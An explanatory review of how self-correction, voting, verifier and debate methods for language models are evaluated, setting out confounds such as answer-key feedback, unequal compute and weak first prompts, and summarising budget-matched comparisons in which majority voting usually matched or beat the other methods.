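# Comparing self-improvement methods for language models fairly when base models, training data and tests differ

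## The methods, and what a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Self-improvement methods are meant to get better answers from such a model by using more computation on each question. Some have the model criticise and rewrite its own answer, some add a second model that checks the first, and some collect many answers and take a vote. Researchers test these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A method that raises accuracy from 70% to 73% gains 3 percentage points. The model that a method starts from is its base model. Some base models have only been pretrained on large amounts of raw text, while others have also been trained to follow instructions.

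*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) already listed dozens of these methods and described the typical one as having three parts: a language model that drafts an answer, a critic that gives feedback and a refiner that repairs the answer. The reported gains are hard to compare because the studies usually differ in much more than the method.

### The methods on one problem

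Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later studies use. One problem, roughly paraphrased, asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A model that misses the "two" counts 48 cookies and answers 3.

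The usual baseline is a single attempt with chain-of-thought prompting, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. This attempt often uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, so the same question gets the same answer each time.

Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), keeps the prompt but replaces greedy decoding with sampling. The program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different reasoning. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The program then compares only the final answers and returns the most frequent one. If eight runs on Beth's cookies give 6 four times, 3 twice, and 5 and 96 once each, it returns 6. The method is also commonly called majority voting,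 although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. It requires no training or second prompt, but a program must be able to match the answers with one another, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

Self-refinement spends the extra calls on improving one answer. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used three prompts to the same model:

1. The first prompt produces a draft, say the one that ends in 3.
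2. The second asks for feedback specific enough to act on. Here it might be that each batch holds two dozen cookies, so the total should be eight dozen.
3. The third gives the model the question, the earlier drafts and the feedback, and asks for a rewrite, which with luck ends in 6.

Feedback and rewriting alternate for a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. This method also involves no training. Its weak point is the feedback, since mistaken feedback can leave a wrong 3 in place or lead the rewrite to change a correct 6 to a 3. A method's net gain is the number of rescues (wrong answers made right) minus the number of regressions (right answers made wrong).

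In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had the model start again instead of editing its previous attempt. An evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong ("check how many dozen are in a batch"), and it sees the last few notes when it tries again. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the rounds run out, and the model's weights never change. The results therefore depend heavily on the evaluator. In the original question-answering experiments, it compared the attempt with the correct answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) withheld the correct answer and had the model judge its own attempt, so the model chooses when to stop. The amount of compute then varies from question to question, and a model that approves everything it writes never retries. This happened with the smallest model in Mirzaei's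 study, so Reflexion was in effect a single attempt for that model.

Like self-consistency, best-of-N samples N answers, but a verifier picks the winner. A good verifier could return 6 even if only one run in eight had found it, which a vote cannot do, but a bad verifier could return the lone 96. To build their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each of some 7,500 training problems, labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. For a test question, they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. The labels are easy to produce but coarse, since a solution that reaches 6 through bad reasoning counts as correct. Mirzaei's version involves no training. The model sees its own eight solutions in a ninth call and picks the one it judges most likely to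 be right. Both methods are called best-of-N, although Cobbe's verifier was trained on roughly 750,000 labelled solutions.

A verifier-refiner pipeline divides the work further. In ART (Ask, Refine, Trust), which Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues presented in *The ART of LLM Refinement* (2023), the base model drafts an answer and a model called the Asker, often much smaller, checks it. The Asker writes the sub-questions that a full solution should answer, such as how many dozen cookies Beth baked, and decides whether the draft answers them. The draft is kept if it does. Otherwise, the base model rewrites it using the sub-questions, and another trained model, the Truster, chooses between the draft and the rewrite. For GSM8K, the researchers trained the Asker on 7,473 worked solutions and then 35,000 labelled drafts, and the Truster on 15,000 examples. The base model needs no additional training.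 *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) doesn't use a trained verifier either, but a long prompt instructing the model to report every error in a proof without fixing any.

| Method | Extra training | Work per question, in the versions above |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | None | N answers (40 in the original experiments) |
| Self-Refine | None | 7 calls with three rounds |
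| Reflexion, model judges itself | None | 1 to 10 calls with up to three rounds |
| Best-of-N, prompted verifier | None | 9 calls with eight samples |
| Best-of-N, trained verifier | Generator and verifier | 100 answers, each with a verifier score |
| ART | Asker and Truster | A draft and a check; if the check fails, a rewrite and a choice |

### Why voting helps, and why it levels off

Voting matters more than the other methods here because it is the serious alternative to them that takes the least compute. It works when correct runs land on the same answer and wrong runs scatter. The cookie problem has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so an answer that turns up in only 20% of runs can still win if the other 80% all differ, as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a pool of responses contains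 12 wrong ones. The expected accuracy of a vote is 20.5% if those 12 all agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote of three runs is then right 65% of the time, a vote of five 68% and a vote of nine 73%, and the figure approaches 100% as more runs are added. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

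Independence is the assumption that fails. A model that misreads "two dozen" once will probably misread it again, and the second mistaken vote adds little information to the first. To see how much this costs, look at how far the share of correct votes strays from its average. With N independent votes its variance is p(1−p)/N, where p is the chance that one vote is right. If the errors of two votes have an average correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1+(N−1)r, because each vote now moves partly together with the N−1 others. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

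$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains this derivation for groups of AI agents, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces the correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies the correction to voting on competition mathematics. At r = 0.3, eight votes count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. Forty votes count as about 3.1, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/r, or about 3.3. Even at r = 0.1, a committee of a thousand counts as only about ten independent voters, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

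The correlation r arises across a set of questions because some are harder for the model than others. For any one question, runs with separate random seeds are independent. An example with two possible answers per question uses three models that are each right 60% of the time on average.

- One is right 60% of the time on every question. Here r is 0, and voting carries it towards 100%.
- One is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Here r is 1, eight votes count as one, and voting changes nothing.
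- One is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Here r works out at 0.375, and eight votes count as 2.2. With many votes it gets the easy half right and the hard half wrong, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

The last model shows a limit of the formula. Effective votes describe how soon additional votes stop mattering, but not the final accuracy. That depends on how often the most common answer is right, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. When the most common answer is wrong, more samples only make the wrong result more certain, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents for small models on hard science questions. A verifier can in principle get past the ceiling, since it may choose an answer that most runs missed. Nitarach uses the term "selection loss" for cases where the correct answer was among the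 samples but voting chose a more common wrong one.

### Five differences that can pass for a better method

Suppose one team reports that its refiner gained 8 points and another reports that voting gained 4. The refiner may be the better method, but the two experiments probably differ in other ways too. Any of those differences that could explain the scores is a confound. Five confounds are common, and each can produce a gain by itself.

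**The base model.** Wang and colleagues ran the same voting procedure, with 40 samples per question, on several models from 2022 and earlier. It raised UL2-20B's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.2 points, from 4.1%, and that of the much larger PaLM-540B by 17.9 points. If two teams had each published one of these gains under a different name for the procedure, one method would have looked more than five times as good as the other.

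**Training data and supervision.** A refiner trained on thousands of worked GSM8K solutions could ignore the draft, solve Beth's problem from scratch and still raise the score, because it has learned grade-school arithmetic. Training the base model on the same solutions might have raised the score as much without a refiner. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it unfair to give the correcting model stronger training than the model that writes the first answer. The source of the training examples matters as well as their number, because if a stronger model wrote them, some of the gain may come from that model's skill.

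**Information available when answering.** If a program compares each answer with the answer key and allows a retry only when the answer is wrong, no correct answer can be lost, so accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing among four options would go from 25% to 58% with two such retries. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified this use of the key in earlier work, including Reflexion, and used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for the setting where a model has no outside feedback. Some outside help is legitimate, since search engines and programs that run code are also available in real use. Kamoi and colleagues ask only that the first answer have the same help where this is easy to provide. For example, if the model that refines an answer can search the web, the model that drafts it should be able to as well.

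**Computation.** Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls to the model, and researchers have often compared such methods with a single call. Mirzaei objects that the same seven calls could be used for seven separate attempts and a vote. If the vote gains just as much, the criticism and rewriting contributed nothing beyond the extra computation they used.

**The test set-up** covers everything else that turns a model into a score: the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the software and hardware, and the rule that extracts an answer from the text. If the rule takes the last number in the response, a model that writes "each person gets 6, out of a total of 96" scores zero despite solving the problem. If the rewriting prompt adds "end with your answer", the rewrite scores a point and the method appears to have fixed a mistake. Effects like this can be large. One model in Nitarach's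 tests got only 3 of 50 problems right because of a format mismatch. Shridhar and colleagues list chain-of-thought scores for ChatGPT on GSM8K from their own runs and three other papers. The scores range from 71.6% to 77.7% before any method is applied, though changes to the model itself may account for part of that. Answer keys also contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors. One of the three samples printed in their paper has guests drink 22 of 36 sodas and gives the number left over as 11 instead of 14.

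### Three questions under one claim

Researchers often say that a method "works" without saying what they compared it with. In an invented example, a base model scores 70% in a single attempt, and a refinement method raises this to 76%. Voting with the same model and the same number of tokens as refinement reaches 79%. A rival method, tested elsewhere, raises a stronger base model from 82% to 85%.

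The refinement method beats a single attempt by 6 points. An experiment can show this with before and after scores alone, provided that the first prompt was a good one and the refinement process had no access to the answer key. Kamoi and colleagues further divide the question of whether refinement helps, according to whether the model improves its answer unaided or with outside information such as search results or extra training.

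The method does not beat other uses of the same resources, because voting did better with the same amount of computation. Testing this requires a baseline that uses as much computation as the method does. If the method involved training, the baseline should also have the same data to learn from. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies of self-correction lacked a strong baseline of this kind.

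These figures don't show whether the method beats its rival on any base model. The rival's 85% is the highest score in the example but also reflects the smallest gain, and neither fact shows what would happen if the two methods swapped models. Finding out requires running both methods on the same base model, and then on several more.

Researchers sometimes move between these questions within a single paper. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of RCI, a self-correction method that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. Kim and colleagues compared the corrected answers only with the model's first answers on arithmetic, but compared RCI with competing methods on a set of computer tasks. Someone who has one model and a fixed budget mostly needs to know how a method compares with other uses of the same resources. Choosing a method for models that do not exist yet requires a comparison across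 base models, which no experiment can fully settle because nobody can test them all. Still, a consistent lead on five quite different models is much better evidence than a wide lead on one.

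## Critical reviews: what the early claims had left uncontrolled

In 2023, several papers reported that language models reasoned better when prompted to check and revise their own answers. Huang and colleagues re-ran some of those experiments later that year, and the gains disappeared once they removed help that a real user would not have. A 2024 critical survey by Kamoi and colleagues covers far more methods but contains no new experiments. The models tested, mostly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, are long out of date, and so are some of the conclusions about what models can do, but the objections to how researchers ran the comparisons still apply.

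### Knowing when to stop

Reflexion and RCI both used the answer key to decide which answers to retry. To see how much this can matter, suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and each time it reconsiders its answers, it corrects 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 8% of the right ones.

- Without the key, the model has to reconsider everything. It rescues 5 of the 25 wrong answers and loses 6 of the 75 right ones, which leaves 74. A second round brings it down to about 73.
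- With the key, a program sends back only the wrong answers. The first round rescues 5 of 25 and the second 4 of the remaining 20, so the score climbs to 80 and then 84.

The model is equally good at revising in both cases. The 11-point gap exists only because the program knows which answers to leave alone.

Huang and colleagues found a gap of about this size for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. They had each model review its previous answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, and ran this both with and without the answer key. They also tested on CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

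| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Two rounds, key decides when to stop (%) | Two rounds, no key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Guessing explains most of GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which seems to be the strongest evidence for self-correction. Each question has five options, so two random retries on each wrong answer, never repeating an option, would find the right one half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%. That leaves about 2 of the 14 points that the model's reflection could explain.

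The finding that revision without the answer key makes results worse is firm for GPT-3.5, which Huang and colleagues ran on the full test sets. It is also firm for Llama-2, which fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. But every model except GPT-3.5 was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 on HotpotQA, so small differences mean little. With the gentlest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question, so the evidence for that model supports "no gain" better than "a loss".

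A simple identity, which Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out, explains why strong models find it so hard to gain. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *s* the share of wrong answers that revision rescues, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,s - a\,h$$

Using the answer key to stop revision once an answer is right sets *h*, the share of right answers that revision spoils, to zero. Without the key, revision raises accuracy only if *s*, the share of wrong answers it repairs, is more than *a*/(1−*a*) times *h*, where *a* is the model's starting accuracy. That ratio is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. In Zhang's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its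 right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

The answer key can also influence results less openly. Someone who tries twenty review prompts and keeps the one that scores best has used the key to choose it, and Huang and colleagues warn that such a search may amount to outside feedback. In a more recent case, Zhang used answers labelled right or wrong to train a classifier that decides when a revision is worth making. Revising every answer took Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3% on BoolQ, while revising only when the classifier recommended it gave 86.0%. Training on labelled answers is legitimate if the test questions are different, but Zhang could not establish that they were for the reported runs and calls the results exploratory.

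### Debate against too few votes

In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, with a vote at the end. Three copies debating for two rounds write nine responses, but Du and colleagues compared this with a vote over three responses.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts and an early version of GPT-3.5, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems where the original had used 100. A single answer scored 76.7%. The full debate scored 83.0%, slightly above the original baseline, a vote of three, at 82.5%. But a vote of nine, which uses as many responses as the full debate, scored 88.2%. Debate scored 83.2% after the first round and 83.0% after the second, while the same three extra responses raised voting from 85.3% to 88.2%. A likely reason is that copies that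 have read each other's answers no longer make independent mistakes, which is also what limits voting in general.

Comparing methods by number of responses slightly favors debate, because it leaves out the tokens used when each debater rereads the others' responses. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens as a nine-answer vote, although the two produced about the same amount of text, and debate was no more accurate.

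Most later work has confirmed the objection. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran five debate methods on four models and nine benchmarks. None of the five beat a single chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. In 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, however, debate beat an answer given without any prompt to reason, so a paper that used only that weak baseline would have reported a success.

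Zhang and colleagues were more hopeful about debates between different models. A debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 76.7%, compared with 72.5% for the mean of the two models answering alone. But that mean is a weak baseline. GPT-4o-mini alone did at least as well as the debate, averaging 77.0% across the nine single-answer scores they list for it.

At least one result favors debate. The debate method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026), which stores experience from earlier cases and weighs answers by confidence, beat voting on all three models tested when both used nine calls. But plain voting has no stored experience, so the result doesn't show that the debating itself was responsible.

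### First prompts that ask for less

Huang and colleagues' last objection concerns Self-Refine. In one of its tasks, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words and was scored on how many of them appeared. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. But their first prompt didn't explicitly require the model to use every word. The feedback step added that requirement by pointing out which words were missing.

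Huang and colleagues measured a rise from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven calls with their own version of GPT-3.5. They then wrote a new first prompt that told the model to include all the words. This prompt scored 81.8% in one call, and applying the original refinement procedure to those better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came mostly from giving the model an instruction during refinement that the first prompt had left out, rather than from self-correction.

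Kamoi and colleagues found an odder case in another Self-Refine task, continuing a conversation with an engaging reply. The prompt for the first reply listed the desired traits, but its entry for "interesting" specified that the response should be *not* interesting. It also called for a reply that was "not very engaging". The feedback prompt then had the model mark replies down for being dull. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model revises harmful answers, has a milder form of the same problem, because the instruction to avoid harm first appears in the revision prompt.

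Huang and colleagues ran the better prompt on the word-inclusion task and found that its effect was larger than the whole reported gain. For the conversation task, Kamoi and colleagues could show only that the gain might be inflated. The model may have followed the strange instruction, or it may have ignored it and copied the style of the example conversations in the prompt. Reading the prompt cannot show which happened, so it does not justify treating the gain as zero. A confound is a reason to rerun an experiment, which may or may not confirm the original result.

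### What each design can establish

Kamoi and colleagues sort published methods by whether they use the "best-possible initial response", a standard that requires a strong first prompt and the same help for drafting as for correcting. CRITIC, which lets a model check its answers with tools, could search the web at both stages on HotpotQA. RARR searches the web only when correcting.

| Class of self-correction | What the correction step has | Example | What a gain can establish |
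|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Nothing that the first answer lacked | Self-critique with equally good prompts | The model can improve its answer unaided |
| Fair, with outside help | Outside information, which the first answer also had wherever practical | CRITIC on HotpotQA | Outside information helps the model to correct itself |
| Unfair | Information that the first answer could have had but did not | RARR | At most, that the final answers beat those of other methods |
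| Unrealistic | The answer key | RCI, and Reflexion on HotpotQA | Nothing about real use |

When a different model makes the corrections, a gain can show that the final answers are better, but not that a model can fix its own mistakes.

Both critiques accept that outside feedback can belong in a fair test, since testing a system without the tools available in real use would understate what it can do. Kamoi and colleagues count Reflexion's coding and game experiments as fair because the feedback came from running the code or playing the game, and code can be run only after it has been written. Feedback is fair if it would still be available when nobody knows the answer. An error message meets this condition, but a match with the HotpotQA answer key does not. A programmer's own unit tests are ordinary feedback, while the hidden tests that determine a benchmark score are effectively an answer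 key.

After sorting the literature this way, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence, up to about May 2024, that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They found wide agreement that good outside feedback helps, and evidence that training on large amounts of feedback data can help too. Most models could use good feedback. The bottleneck was producing it, because recognising a mistake is often as hard as avoiding one.

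The exceptions are tasks where checking is much easier than answering. One is listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Another is the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers and checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic.

Because strong baselines were so rare, Kamoi and colleagues did not conclude whether self-correction beats voting or best-of-N. Some of the methods might have beaten them in a fair comparison.

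The survey ends with two checklists. According to the one for claims of success, researchers should state which question the experiment addresses, keep the correct answers out of the process and report the resources used for any training. Depending on the question, they should either use the best possible first answer or compare against baselines with comparable computation. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend scoring the feedback itself, for example by how often the model spots its own errors.

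The checklist for failures is shorter but just as useful, because a bad prompt can easily produce a negative result. It requires researchers to state which question the result answers, use strong correction prompts and disclose any omitted tools that a real user would have. By that standard, Huang and colleagues' title, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, is broader than what they tested. They compared three short review prompts on two models, without tools, and they say they did not mean the title as an outright dismissal.

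### What later models and prompts changed

Critics first challenged the review prompts. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. In their example, a model asked where one can find a snake in tall grass correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it reasons that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest", but it keeps "field" when asked neutrally to verify the answer.

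Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts on four models, with the temperature at zero. The fault-finding set cut GPT-4's average accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5%, while the neutral set raised it to 89.7%. With the neutral set, all four models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average. Wording can therefore determine whether accuracy rises or falls, which is a correction to Huang and colleagues. However, the gains from the neutral set are small for three calls instead of one, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the method with voting.

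The reported gains for the Qwen 2.5 models are much larger, but they look suspicious. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model initially scored 74.5%, well below the 3-billion-parameter model's 85.2%, and correction then raised its score by 14 points. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school arithmetic. More probably, a problem with the prompt or the answer extraction lowered its initial score, and the second pass fixed that problem.

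Zhang's 2026 study is much broader, with 29 open-weight models, and its results are mixed. Revision without outside feedback lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tested five revision instructions on 11 models, holding the first BoolQ answers fixed, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, so neutral wording evidently helps but doesn't guarantee a gain.

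The most striking gain in the study was Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Even after revising its answers, the model scored below the 46.8% that Mistral-7B, an older model of similar size, got on its first attempt in Liu and colleagues' tests. Weak first answers are again a likely explanation for the gain.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that a stronger model fixed a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one on a harder version of GSM8K. GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time fixed 16.7%. The suggested explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are deeper. That may be true, but the DeepSeek model made about 30 errors on the 500 questions, so its 16.7% represents roughly five successful repairs.

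Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* and provide the best evidence that the 2023 verdict was too sweeping. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them is easy. Having the model review its answer raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and it turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the questions. This is the kind of exception that Kamoi and colleagues had described.

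On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose answers are harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves as they reason. Kamoi and colleagues noted the start of this trend in OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to recognise its mistakes before it answers. For such models, the "first answer" in a before-and-after comparison already contains some revision.

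Stav and colleagues did not test sampling or voting, so they left open the gap that Kamoi and colleagues criticized in 2024. For SAT, the obvious alternative would be very easy to run: draw several sets of values from the model and have a few lines of code return any set that satisfies the formula.

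## Experiments that give prompted methods the same budget

Huang and colleagues gave debate and voting the same budget by comparing nine debate responses with a vote over nine responses. Matching budgets across many methods is harder because the methods produce very different amounts of text, and some have no stopping point fixed in advance. Prompted methods are the simplest to start with because they don't change the model's weights, so there is no training data to account for.

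### A shared cap

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) limited every method to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. Within 20 calls, self-consistency could draw 20 samples, a debate could run six copies of the model for three rounds (18 calls), and Reflexion could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them (19 calls). The main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets.

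Voting beat debate and Reflexion on four of the datasets and roughly matched them on the fifth, HotpotQA. In the first round of debate, the six copies answer independently, so debate and voting are identical for the first six calls. After that, the copies read one another's answers and their own become more alike, and accuracy rises more slowly with further calls than it does with fresh samples.

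The clear exception was the Game of 24, on which Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts. In this method, the model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues only from the promising ones. With GPT-4 it beat voting by a wide margin even at equal cost, because voting stopped improving early, but with GPT-3.5 it did worse than voting. When GPT-4 did both the proposing and the rating, it solved 76% of 100 puzzles for about $160. Using GPT-3.5 for the rating gave 72% for about $34, while using GPT-3.5 to propose and GPT-4 to rate gave only 38%. Some skill at rating was still necessary, since accuracy fell steeply when a program picked the branches at random.

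On ordinary questions, the models were poor at judging their own answers. GPT-4 accepted 99% of its correct answers on GSM8K but rejected only 16% of its wrong ones, and it rejected only 3% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA. A method that retries when the model rejects its own answer will therefore rarely retry.

Wang and colleagues gave no error bars. Mirzaei later estimated that 100 questions leave a margin of error of roughly 3 to 8 points on the difference between two methods, which is larger than many of the differences being compared. Sharing a budget limit also doesn't make methods use the same amount, since some stop far below it.

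### Pricing each method against a curve

In July 2026, Mirzaei repeated the comparison with seven methods, three sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The two smaller models ran all seven methods and the largest ran four, which makes 36 comparisons. There was no shared cap on the total. Mirzaei measured what each method spent and then worked out what voting would have scored for the same amount:

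1. **Draw a pool.** The model solves each question 16 times, independently, at temperature 0.7. A program stores every solution and its length.
2. **Build the curve.** To find the score of a four-sample vote, the program picks four of the 16 solutions at random, takes the vote and adds up their lengths. It does this 200 times, and then repeats the process for other numbers of samples from 1 to 16. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens with no further calls to the model.
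3. **Measure the method.** The program counts every token the method writes, including critiques, reflections and debate messages. Self-Refine with the 3B model wrote 2,705 tokens per MATH-500 question. A single solution averages about 550, so the same tokens would buy 4.9 samples.
4. **Interpolate.** The curve has points at four and six samples, and a straight line between them gives 63.7% at 2,705 tokens. Self-Refine scored 58.7%, a loss of 5.1 points before rounding.
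5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Both procedures answer the same 150 questions, so the program takes the difference on each one. It then draws 150 questions from this set with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages runs from −10.5 to +0.1 points here, so the loss could be chance.

This last step is the paired bootstrap. Pairing helps because a hard question is hard for both procedures, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The interval accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from the random seeds, because Mirzaei ran each sampled method only once. The design can usually detect differences of five or six points, but it could miss smaller benefits.

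A user could achieve the interpolated score on average by drawing four samples for some questions and six for others.

### Nothing beat the curve

The table shows how many points each method scored above or below voting at the same number of written tokens. Differences in bold remain significant after correcting for the number of methods in the column. "Forced" Reflexion is Mirzaei's variant, which always reflects and retries three times.

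| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH-500 | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH-500 | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve (plan first, then answer) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1** |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
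| Best-of-eight, model picks | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1** | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method is reliably better than voting. Ten of the 36 differences are reliably worse, and the other 26 could be chance. A stricter correction across all 36 at once leaves two losses, best-of-eight for the 3B model on MATH-500 and forced Reflexion for the 7B model on MATH-500. (Some passages of the paper still count 28 comparisons and six losses. Those figures come from an earlier run and match the 1.5B and 3B columns.)

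The six positive differences are weak evidence for any method. All of them come from a greedy attempt, Plan-and-Solve, or Reflexion on the smallest model, where it never produced a reflection. Each of these amounts to one greedy attempt, and the curve at that budget represents little more than one sample at temperature 0.7, so the comparison is mostly between greedy decoding and sampling.

Self-Refine also fails to beat even one greedy attempt, although it used five to six times as many tokens. Its accuracy is the same to the decimal place in five of the six columns and lower in the sixth.

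### Judging against counting

With best-of-N, the model can choose one of eight solutions, or a program can count the answers in the same eight. This allows a cleaner test because only the last step differs.

| Model and benchmark | One sample (%) | Model picks from eight (%) | Vote on the same eight (%) | Picking minus voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 |
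| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 |

For models smaller than 7B, picking from eight solutions was hardly better than taking a single sample, and for the 3B model on MATH-500 it was worse. The smallest model chose the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time, which is nearly the same as taking a single sample.

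At 7B the gap is small enough to be chance, but mainly because the 7B model disagreed with the vote less often. It disagreed on 8 of 150 GSM8K questions, compared with 30 for the smallest model, and on 24 MATH-500 questions, compared with 55. When the model and the vote disagreed and one of them was right, it was the model in at most a third of cases, at every size. Judging can only beat voting if that share exceeds one half. There were so few disagreements at 7B that a larger model could easily behave differently. A better prompt might also help, since Mirzaei used a single short question about which solution was most likely correct.

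### Methods that silently do not run

Reflexion never retried with the 1.5B model, yet it scored 74.0% on GSM8K, matching debate while using an eighth of the tokens. A table of accuracies alone would have made it look like one of the best methods for that model. With the 3B model, the same code retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Mirzaei therefore recommends reporting how often the optional part of a method runs.

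The 74.0% result also helps gauge the noise. It and the plain greedy baseline of 72.0% each came from what was in effect one greedy attempt, yet they differ by three questions.

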